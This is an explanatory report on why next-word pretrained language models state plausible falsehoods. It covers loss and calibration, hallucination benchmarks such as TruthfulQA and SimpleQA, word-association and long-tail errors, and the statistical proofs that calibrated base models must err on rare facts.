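# Next-word pretraining, factual hallucination, and training on text annotated with explanations

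## What next-word prediction trains, and how hallucination is measured

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of ordinary writing to predict the next word from the words so far. Models trained this way write fluently and can reproduce a great deal of information, but they also produce false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. Many researchers trace the falsehoods to the prediction task. One proposed remedy is to add short explanations to the training text of why a word follows from what came before, or a note that nothing earlier could have predicted it. Thoughts of Words, a method from 2024, attaches such explanations to single words. Training on this text might improve a model's reasoning, and it might reduce its false statements of fact, but the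 two effects need to be tested separately.

### Tokens, loss and generation

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a text it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine those probabilities, so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher one. The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, which Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, write in its standard form:

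$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \sum_{i} \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is a text from the training collection $\mathcal{D}$, $x_i$ is its $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ are the tokens before it, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token, summed over the tokens in a text and then averaged over texts. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the loss per token.

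Suppose a text begins "The capital of France" and continues with the tokens "is", "Paris" and a full stop, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.11, and the average is 0.73. If training raises the probability of "Paris" to 0.8, the average falls to 0.34. A token's loss is zero if the model predicted it with certainty and large if the model had nearly ruled it out.

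Now take a case where texts disagree. An invented composer appears in many documents, always after the same preceding words. In 60% of them the sentence "She was born in" continues with "Vienna", and in 40% with "Prague". If the model gives Vienna the probability $q$ and Prague the rest, the average loss on that token is

$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln (1-q).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.6/q = 0.4/(1-q)$, so the minimum lies at $q = 0.6$, where the loss is 0.673. An even split gives a loss of 0.693, and assigning 0.99 to Vienna gives 1.85. The formula doesn't include the composer's real birthplace, so even if she was born in Prague, the model with the lowest loss assigns 60% to Vienna. Context can help. If careful encyclopedias write "Prague" and gossip columns write "Vienna", the model can use the preceding words to predict differently in each. This example depends on false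 sentences in the training text. According to a statistical proof from 2025, base models must make some errors even when the text contains none.

To generate text, a program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the program uses the probabilities unchanged, so it writes that the composer comes from Vienna in about six runs out of ten. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so it writes Vienna every time. Lowering the temperature makes the output more consistent, which in this case means the program gives the false answer more often.

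### From base model to assistant

This first stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If the text is a question, the model may answer it, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for good responses.

Developers can also continue next-word training of a pretrained model on new text. This is called continual pretraining, or mid-training when it comes just before post-training. Most experiments with explanatory annotations work this way because pretraining a large model from scratch is expensive.

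Distillation means training one model on text that another, usually stronger, model wrote. DeepSeek, for example, trained several smaller models on long worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. Annotation methods usually involve distillation too, because a model writes the explanations. A gain from annotation may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge rather than from the explanatory form.

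In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write intermediate steps before its answer, so the later tokens can build on the earlier ones. This doesn't change the model's parameters.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own text, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more probable. A common rule, which Li and Ng (2025) formalize in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The expected reward is then the probability of a correct answer, and an honest "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a fabrication.

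### What counts as a hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers call such outputs plausible falsehoods. In this report, hallucination likewise means a plausible but false statement of fact by a model, which excludes gibberish and spelling mistakes.

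Faulty reasoning can also produce false answers. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) reports that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123. The right answer is 152,643, which anyone can work out from the question by following rules. A stranger's birthday can't be worked out this way, because training either left the date in the model's parameters or did not. If the date is missing, more careful reasoning could at most lead the model to say so. Better scores in arithmetic or logic are therefore weak evidence about hallucination.

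A model can also contradict a document the user supplied. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If the user asks where the games took place according to the document, a model that answers "Paris" fails the task, even though the answer is true. The literature often calls this an intrinsic hallucination, and summarisation tests measure it.

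Bang and colleagues instead define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or the input, whether or not it is true. By this definition, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host is out of date but not hallucinating. The distinction has some merit because new information can fix an outdated answer, while an invented one is fixed by abstaining. But the definition is hard to apply because, as Liu and colleagues note, outside researchers usually can't access the pretraining corpus. Most tests compare answers with the facts. Kalai and colleagues add that their argument holds under both definitions if the training text contains no errors, because the text then supports no false statements.

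### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, the test that appears most often in this literature, has 817 questions in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They tried these on the largest GPT-3 model and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without trying them on the model. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis.

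The test targets imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that are probable given the training text. The composer's Vienna is an error of the same kind. Because of this design, the test covers errors that many people repeat, but few errors about obscure facts that hardly anyone has written down.

In the original form, the model writes a sentence or two, and human graders or a trained grading model judge it. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always answered "No comment" would score 100% for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore also graded whether answers were informative. A question-answering model with only 60 million parameters gave truthful answers 58.0% of the time, and GPT-3, which is some 3,000 times larger, did so 58.1% of the time under its best prompt. Answers that were both truthful and informative made up 8.0% of the small model's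 answers, 21.4% of GPT-3's, and 87% of those from a human with internet access.

Those results are from 2021, when larger models in the same family tended to be less truthful. That pattern no longer holds. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, the most capable models now often score best, and even base models seem to improve with size.

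Many papers use a multiple-choice form instead, partly because it suits base models, since the test doesn't require the model to follow instructions. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes the two common versions, MC1 and MC2. In MC1, one option is true, and the model's choice is the option it gives the highest probability. In MC2, several options may be true, and the score is the share of probability the model gives to the true ones.

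A score on such a test means little without the score expected from random guessing. With $k$ options and one right answer, guessing scores $1/k$ on average, which is 50% with two options and 20% with five. Accounts of MC1 differ on whether it has four or five options in total or four or five false options plus the true one, so chance is between 17% and 25%. On MC2, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores the share of options that are true, such as 43% with three true and four false. Tests can be compared by the fraction of the gap between chance and a perfect score that a model closes, $(s-c)/(1-c)$, where $s$ is the score and $c$ is chance. A score of 60% closes half the gap on a five-option test but only a fifth on a two-option test. In 2021, no model did significantly better than random guessing on the multiple-choice task.

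The multiple-choice form has other problems. Several false options are often paraphrases of each other, so a model can pick the odd one out without any knowledge of the subject. The creators therefore added a version with one true and one false option. Scores on the old and new versions were very similar, which suggests that models had not exploited the flaw much. The wording of the options still gives clues to the answer. *Judging by the cover*, an audit of the benchmark, found that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones, so a model could score higher just by becoming more inclined to say "No". Bang and colleagues add that some reference answers are wrong and that the questions have ended up in training data. Given these problems, a gain of a point or two on TruthfulQA shows very little.

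### HaluEval

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) instead tests whether models can recognise hallucinated text. It contains 35,000 samples. For 30,000 of them, ChatGPT wrote a plausible but false version of a correct answer, summary or line of dialogue. For example, it changed "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70". A second step selected the most convincing fakes. The other 5,000 samples are real ChatGPT replies to general requests, which human labellers checked.

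In the standard test, the model is given either the genuine or the fake version and labels it as containing a hallucination or not, so random guessing would score about 50%. ChatGPT itself scored 62.6% on question answering and 58.5% on summaries. Li and Ng instead give the model two candidate answers and have it pick the correct one, where guessing would also score about 50%.

For the 5,000 general replies, the right baseline is a program that always gives the same answer, rather than a coin flip. The labellers found hallucinations in 977 of the replies, or 19.5%, so a program that called every reply clean would score 80.5%, and one that called every reply hallucinated would score 19.5%. ChatGPT scored 79.4%, two older OpenAI models scored 80.4%, and the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna scored 20.5% and 19.5%. These scores are so close to the baselines that they probably reflect each model's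 habitual answer and very little ability to recognize hallucinations.

Length alone may reveal some of HaluEval's fake answers, because the instruction to ChatGPT allowed a fake answer to be about five words longer than the true one. HaluEval results are also only indirect evidence about hallucination, since even a model that reliably recognises false text may still write it.

### Tests that count abstentions

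The most direct tests of whether a model states fewer falsehoods use short factual questions and count wrong answers separately from refusals. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Each question has one answer that should not change over time. A grading model marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of SimpleQA, keeps this scheme.

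In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built a harder test of 6,000 questions on 42 professional and academic topics, and instructed models to answer only when confident. They report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. Their hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. Their net index is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, per hundred questions.

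An invented model and some possible results of further training show how these figures come apart on 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30% | 29% | +10 |
| More facts, more guessing | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40% | 83% | −10 |
| Same facts, more abstaining | 30 | 5 | 65 | 30% | 7% | +25 |
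| Far more facts | 80 | 12 | 8 | 80% | 60% | +68 |

Accuracy alone would make the second row look like progress, even though the number of false statements more than doubled. It would not show the improvement in the third row.

Real models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% of the questions correctly and 90.5% incorrectly. Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% correctly but only 19.6% incorrectly, because it declined three-quarters of the questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's own models on the same test. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly.

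The fourth row also has a counterpart. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. Those two numbers imply wrong answers on about 12% of all questions and a hallucination rate of about 57%. The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for two Gemini 4 models and 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The hallucination rate measures how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, so estimating how many false statements a user will meet requires the count of wrong answers instead.

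The value of abstaining depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Wei and colleagues suggest awarding 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and $-p$ for a wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability $t$ then earns $t - (1-t)p$ on average, which is positive only if $t$ exceeds $p/(1+p)$. With $p = 9$, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The net index of Jackson and colleagues sets $p = 1$, so the threshold is 50%. Plain accuracy sets $p = 0$, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining.

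A model can abstain at the right moments only if its probabilities match how often it is correct. This match is called calibration. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 75% confidence, three quarters should be correct. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence and found that they consistently overstated it. They also asked each question 100 times and compared how often an answer recurred with how often it was right. By this measure, OpenAI's o1-preview was close to calibrated. Even a model that predicts text well may have confidence that doesn't match its accuracy, as in the composer example. If the model says "Vienna" 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated to what people wrote, but all of those answers are wrong about her birthplace.

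## 2013 to 2025: evidence that models learn word associations in place of facts

A model places the invented composer in Vienna because people wrote false sentences about her. Text can also mislead a model even when every sentence is true, because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Researchers who extracted knowledge from text ran into this problem years before large language models existed.

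### What writers leave out

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme used the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how common something is and how often people write about it. They used Knext, a program that parsed sentences and turned them into general claims about the world. Knext extracted the claim that a person may have eyes 934,721 times, but the claim that a person may have a spleen only 1,568 times. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times, and "was late" was fifteen times as common as "was on time". Per mile travelled in the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes, but people wrote about plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

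Gordon and Van Durme's explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. People who write that they paid for a book rarely add that they then owned it, because readers can infer that. Text therefore omits many of the steps that connect one statement to the next. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024), who introduced Thoughts of Words in *ToW*, argue that models learn trivial reasoning inefficiently because writers leave it out. This is the first of their two criticisms of next-word prediction.

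The 2013 counts describe text and are weak evidence about models. Knext used only its tallies, whereas a language model predicts each word from its context and can give "spleen" a high probability after "the surgeon removed her ruptured". Text also conveys obvious facts indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually do.

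Reporting bias is also a poor explanation for why a model invents a birthday, because writers don't leave out a little-known person's date of birth on the assumption that readers already know it. Reporting bias is some reason to think that raw text teaches reasoning inefficiently, but a much weaker reason to blame raw text for false statements of fact.

### Misconceptions and model size

TruthfulQA is the best-known evidence that models repeat what people write. Its 2021 results for GPT-3 are below, next to those for LLaMA, a family of base models Meta released in 2023.

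| Model | Parameters | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA | 7 billion | 33% | 29% |
| LLaMA | 13 billion | 47% | 41% |
| LLaMA | 33 billion | 52% | 48% |
| LLaMA | 65 billion | 57% | 53% |

Truthfulness fell by almost half from the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, partly because the small models gave true but uninformative answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose slightly overall.

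Lin and colleagues had chosen many of the questions by trying them on the largest GPT-3, so they needed to check whether the wording had merely confused that model. GPT-Neo and GPT-J, open models that played no part in the selection, showed a similar decline, from 43.6% truthful at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. These checks make odd phrasing an unlikely explanation, though Lin and colleagues could not rule out subtler weaknesses related to meaning. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classes the result as unwanted imitation, a separate category from cases where a model can't override a word's usual meaning.

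Lin and colleagues already report the later reversal of this trend in an appendix. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind improved with size again at the largest sizes, but Anthropic's model did so only after training that built in a prompt encouraging honest and helpful answers. Without that training, its performance declined with size, as it had in earlier models.

The LLaMA results are stronger evidence because those models had no such training. *LLaMA* (2023) used automated graders where Lin and colleagues used people, but the two kinds of grader had agreed closely on the largest GPT-3. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) reported no known leakage of the test questions into LLaMA's training text. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared many models on the multiple-choice form and found that scores correlated positively with general capability (0.70 for base models and 0.81 for chat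 models).

So next-word training does not necessarily make larger models repeat more misconceptions. One possible reason is that larger models are better at recognising from context when a careful writer would give the correct answer.

Some of the later improvement on multiple-choice versions may also come from clues in the options' wording. *Judging by the cover* measures the strength of these clues with a simple classifier that uses six surface features, including length and the number of negations. The classifier was not given the questions, but it separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. These clues affect the comparison in *Safetywashing*, but they can't explain the LLaMA scores in the table, because those models wrote their own answers.

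### Facts that few documents mention

TruthfulQA's questions are about subjects that many people have written about. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) also examined subjects that few people have written about. For each question in two large factual sets, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They then compared these counts with models' accuracy. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

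The count is a rough measure, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. For each of 300 questions, the researchers checked one document that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. A third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that obscure questions aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the effect of the documents directly by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on a standard web collection and once on the same collection without any document relevant to a sample of questions. This removed about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally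 had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on those that had few. The second model's shorter training run made it slightly worse in general, but the experiment is still good evidence that the documents themselves produce the accuracy.

When the researchers gave models a paragraph containing the answer, the disadvantage of rare subjects disappeared. The models could answer from text about those subjects but had not stored the facts. Accuracy on rare subjects rose slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended BLOOM's trend and estimated that matching human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents would take more than $10^{18}$ parameters, although their introduction gives $10^{15}$.

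That estimate is dated because it extends the trend of one 2022 model family. Recent scores on AA-Omniscience suggest how much recall has improved, though that test doesn't sort its questions by the number of relevant training documents. However, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, still describes persistent failures on knowledge that appears infrequently in training data.

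A fact's rarity explains why a model doesn't know it, but not why the model answers anyway. Kandpal and colleagues measured accuracy using prompts that listed answered questions before a new one, a format that encourages guessing. The statistical proof from 2025 links rarity to guessing by showing what a model must do with facts that appear only once in its training data.

### Associated words that displace the answer

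When a model guesses, it may choose a word that often appears alongside the subject. Kang and Choi (2023) tested this in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, using unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". They used GPT-J and three smaller GPT-Neo models, whose training text is public, and counted the documents in which each subject appeared with each possible answer.

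GPT-J completed "Yutaka Abe died in" with Tokyo, which appeared with his name in 43 documents. The correct answer, Kyoto, appeared with it in 14. The model also named Google as the owner of Bell Labs, when the dataset's answer was Nokia. Google appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents and Nokia in 1,744. In 38% of all its errors, GPT-J chose a word that appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. That share was 0% where the correct answer had the strongest link to the subject and 95% where it had the weakest.

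Much of that increase is arithmetically inevitable, because nearly any wrong word appears with the subject more often than a correct answer that almost never does, and no wrong word can appear with it more often than a correct answer that is already the most frequent. The overall figure is more informative. It implies that at most 38% of the errors occur because a word that appears more often with the subject displaces the correct answer.

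Word association often gives the right answer, which helps explain why training favours it. Kang and Choi tested a rule that took all the dataset's answers for a relation, such as birthplaces, and picked the one that appeared with the subject in the most documents. The rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J did when limited to the same candidates. Further training on facts made the models more accurate, but they still did worse on rare facts, even those included in that training. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse on rare facts, although Kang and Choi had to estimate rarity from GPT-J's training text because OpenAI's was undisclosed.

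Better models may still get rare facts wrong, but without falling back on popular answers. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested whether models knew the identification codes of concepts in ontologies, which are structured catalogues. Accuracy rose with the number of web documents that paired a code with its concept. When Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash were wrong, their answers tended to be codes that appeared often on the web. GPT-4's errors showed no such tendency.

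In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu attribute the problem to how models learn. They found that models trained further on a small number of texts tend to learn which words occur together instead of the factual relation between them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that reads about one brand's red shoes so often that it calls another brand's blue shoes red. Their PretrainRL method acts on this kind of imbalance.

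*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) expresses this effect as a formula. The rate of false answers rises linearly with the logarithm of how many times more common the dominant fact is than the one it obscures, so each doubling of that ratio adds about the same number of percentage points. The law also predicts more such errors in larger models, the opposite of the trend on TruthfulQA since 2021. Both results can hold because the law concerns one kind of error, and newer models differ from older ones in much more than size.

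Zucchet and colleagues, in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), studied when false confidence appears during training. They trained models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen. The models first learned general statistics, such as which answers were common overall. Their performance then stalled before they learned which details belonged to which person. The models began to hallucinate about unfamiliar people at the same time as they learned these details, not earlier in training.

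Associations can also lead to wrong answers when a model has learned the relevant fact. In *Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains* (2024), Bangzheng Li and colleagues began with questions that models answered correctly and with high confidence. They replaced the key name in each question with a chain of clues, so the model had to identify the person or thing before answering. Models often gave wrong answers based on associations with words in the clues.

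Xu and colleagues cite this study for their second complaint. They argue that next-word training treats every word equally, so models link words that occur together and then use those links on problems where the links are irrelevant. The study supports that claim for reasoning. But it started from questions the models could already answer, so it doesn't show that the same mechanism causes errors about facts a model never learned.

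### The Bruce Lee example

Xu and colleagues illustrate both complaints with a passage about the actor and martial artist Bruce Lee. He meets a film director at noon, and their lunch lasts two hours. No flight to Hong Kong leaves after 2 pm, so he misses an event there. The passage doesn't state that noon plus two hours is 2 pm, so readers must work that out to see why lunch made him miss the flight.

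The researchers then asked GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether Lee was absent from an event at the University of Washington on August 2, 1964. The model replied that he was there and described Lee and his students demonstrating kung fu. Xu and colleagues conclude that it used words commonly associated with Lee's name and failed to follow the reasoning the passage suggests.

The kung fu demonstration plausibly came from word association. However, the passage mentions neither the university nor the date, and the event Lee misses appears to be in Hong Kong. Even a perfect reasoner could not tell from it whether Lee attended something on campus, so the right response would have been to say that the passage doesn't answer the question.

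The example also doesn't show which kind of failure occurred, because the researchers label the passage as pretraining text and don't make clear whether GPT-4-Turbo had it in the prompt. If the passage was in the prompt, the model failed to use a document it had been given. Otherwise, the model lacked the information and invented an answer, and better arithmetic would not have helped. A more informative test would put the passage in the prompt, ask about the event it describes, and then replace Lee with an unknown person. If the model answered correctly only for the unknown person, its associations with Lee would be the likely cause of the error.

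### Repeated falsehoods, misleading associations and rare facts

A model can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. Suppose again that the composer was born in Prague and a model says Vienna. In the original example, most documents that name her birthplace are wrong, so adding more text with the same mix of claims won't help. Developers would have to remove false documents, teach the model to favour reliable ones, or train it to do something other than imitate text.

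Suppose every document about her birth correctly places it in Prague, but she spent her career in Vienna and most articles about her mention Vienna. The training text contains no false statements, but the model has learned to associate her name with Vienna without learning how the two are related. An explanation in the training text might help if it identified the words that distinguish where she was born from where she worked.

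If only one document mentions her birthplace, the model may never have stored it and cannot infer it from her name. The model needs more documents that state the fact, a way to look it up, or a tendency to abstain. Rare facts are also the most exposed to misleading associations, since few documents counter a frequent pairing such as her name with Vienna.

Explanations could even reinforce repeated falsehoods. A note explaining why "Vienna" follows from the earlier text would further train the model to predict it. For the rare birthplace, the most useful note would be that the earlier text gives no basis for predicting the word. Such notes might teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact, or they might only teach it to label words in training text as unpredictable.

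## 2023 to 2025: the statistical argument that base models must make errors

When base models haven't stored a fact, they often invent one instead of leaving it out or admitting ignorance. Kalai and Vempala (2024) gave a mathematical explanation in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, first circulated in 2023. They argue that a model that predicts text well must give some probability to statements it has never seen, and that most of the statements it produces that way are false. The argument holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

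"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard should suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", because people often write that. But a program that makes up a whole sentence like this about a named person will almost always state something false. Both can use exactly the same probabilities, which are good for predicting what people write but unreliable as a source of claims.

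### Arbitrary and derivable facts

Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, which follow from rules, such as the results of arithmetic, from arbitrary facts, which one has to look up, such as a stranger's birthday or last Tuesday's lunch. Their theorem covers only arbitrary facts, and they see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic ones wrong.

They also assume unusually simple conditions. Each training document states at most one arbitrary fact, and states it correctly. The documents are independent draws from a source that never changes, and the model writes without a prompt. False statements greatly outnumber true ones, and the training text gives no hint about which unseen statements are true. This last assumption excludes cases such as people who eat the same lunch every day, since a model could learn the habit and guess well.

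Most of these assumptions make the model's task easier than it is in practice, so a model that errs under them should also err on messier text. But Kalai and Vempala concede that some complications of real text, such as several facts in one document, might lower the minimum error rate.

### Estimating what the training text left out

The theorem requires an estimate of how much the training text left out. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a collection contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, covering 400 well-known people 20 times each and another 2,000 people once each. To estimate the chance that the next statement from the same source concerns somebody new, the Good-Turing method divides the number of facts that appear exactly once by the total number of statements. That gives 2,000 out of 10,000, or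 20%.

This works because a statement removed at random from the collection stands in for the next one the source will produce. The remaining 9,999 statements lack its fact only if that fact appeared once in the collection, which happens 20% of the time.

This 20% is the singleton rate. It is a share of all statements, counting repeats. The share of people is much higher, since 2,000 of the 2,400 people, or 83%, appear only once. Collecting more text doesn't necessarily lower the rate, because new documents mention new obscure people. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many collections, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. Developers also delete duplicate documents, which creates more singletons.

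### The 2024 bound

A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the statements it produces with probability $z$ each have an average probability of $z$ in the source of the training text. If 20% of new statements from that source concern facts absent from the training text, a calibrated model must also produce unseen statements about 20% of the time. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and few are true, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

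With a probability of at least $1-\eta$ over the choice of training text, Kalai and Vempala prove that

$$h \;\ge\; m \;-\; \text{Mis} \;-\; \frac{3}{\eta}\cdot\frac{|F|}{|H|} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\eta)}{n}}.$$

Here $h$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, $m$ is the singleton rate, and $n$ is the number of training documents. $|F|$ and $|H|$ are the numbers of possible true and false statements. $\text{Mis}$ measures the model's miscalibration on a scale from 0 (perfectly calibrated) to 1.

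Suppose the singleton rate is 20%, there are a million false statements for each true one, and the training text has a million documents. At 99% confidence, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.0062, so a perfectly calibrated model must state falsehoods at least 19.3% of the time.

This version of the bound works poorly for birthdays. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82. Subtracting that from 0.20 gives a negative number, which makes the bound uninformative. This version works better for lunches and citations, where almost any combination of details is false.

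Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody could raise the bound much in general. They describe a program that usually repeats memorized facts but, at a rate equal to the singleton rate, picks an unseen statement at random instead. This program is useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its error rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

### From generating statements to classifying them

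Kalai and colleagues generalized the result in 2025 by comparing the task of generating valid statements with the task of deciding whether a given statement is valid, which they call Is-It-Valid. They prove that generating is at least as hard as classifying, in the sense that a calibrated model that would classify badly must also generate errors.

Imagine a world of 100 people whose birthdays come up equally often. A base model has learned 80 of them and gives each a probability of 1%. It has no information about the other 20 people except their names, so it spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 7,300 possible combinations of those names with a date. Their inequality applies to this model as follows:

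$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

- $V$ is the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Here $|V| = 100$ and $|E| = 36{,}400$.
- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates a statement from $E$.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate when the model serves as a classifier. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Half of the test statements are true ones from the source of the training text, and half are errors drawn at random.
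- $\delta$ is the gap between two probabilities: that the model generates a statement it would accept, and that the source produces one. It is a weak measure of miscalibration.

The model gives each of the 7,300 uncertain statements slightly less than $1/|E|$, so the classifier rejects them all. The classifier makes no mistakes on the false statements but rejects 20% of the true ones. True statements are half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 10%. The model produces acceptable statements 80% of the time, as the source does, so $\delta = 0$. The inequality gives a minimum error rate of $0.2 - 0.0027$, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 20% times 364/365, or 19.9%.

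The proof treats accepted and rejected statements separately. Each false statement that the classifier accepts adds $1/(2|E|)$ to its error rate, but the model generates that statement with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. The classifier's other mistakes are the true statements it rejects. If the model is calibrated, it generates rejected statements about as often as the source does. The model gives each rejected statement a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the true ones account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the total probability it gives to rejected statements, and errors make up the rest.

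Kalai and colleagues then extend the result to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know", which counts as valid. For arbitrary facts, they prove with 99% confidence that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta,$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to prompt $c$. For birthdays $|E_c|$ is 364, so the second term is only 0.0055, and this version does apply to them. Their own example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The correction terms lower that figure for smaller collections:

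| Training examples about birthdays | Minimum error rate of a calibrated model |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

These rates apply if users ask about each person in proportion to how often that person appears in the training text. Users who ask mostly about obscure people would see more errors.

Neither proof depends on a model writing one word at a time. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so a model that assigned probabilities to whole documents and fitted the same text equally well would face the same bound. The errors come from fitting the distribution of text with limited data, so blaming next-word prediction in particular is a little misleading, although developers use it to do the fitting.

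### Why training produces calibration

The bounds would matter little if trained models were badly calibrated, because $\text{Mis}$ or $\delta$ could then cancel the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that minimizing the loss makes $\delta$ small. Let $A$ be the set of statements that the classifier accepts. Multiply the model's probability for each of them by a factor $s$, then rescale all probabilities so that they still add up to 1. If $\hat p(A)$ is the model's total probability for $A$ and $p(A)$ is the source's, the new loss is

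$$L(s) = L(1) - p(A)\ln s + \ln\big(s\,\hat p(A) + 1 - \hat p(A)\big),$$

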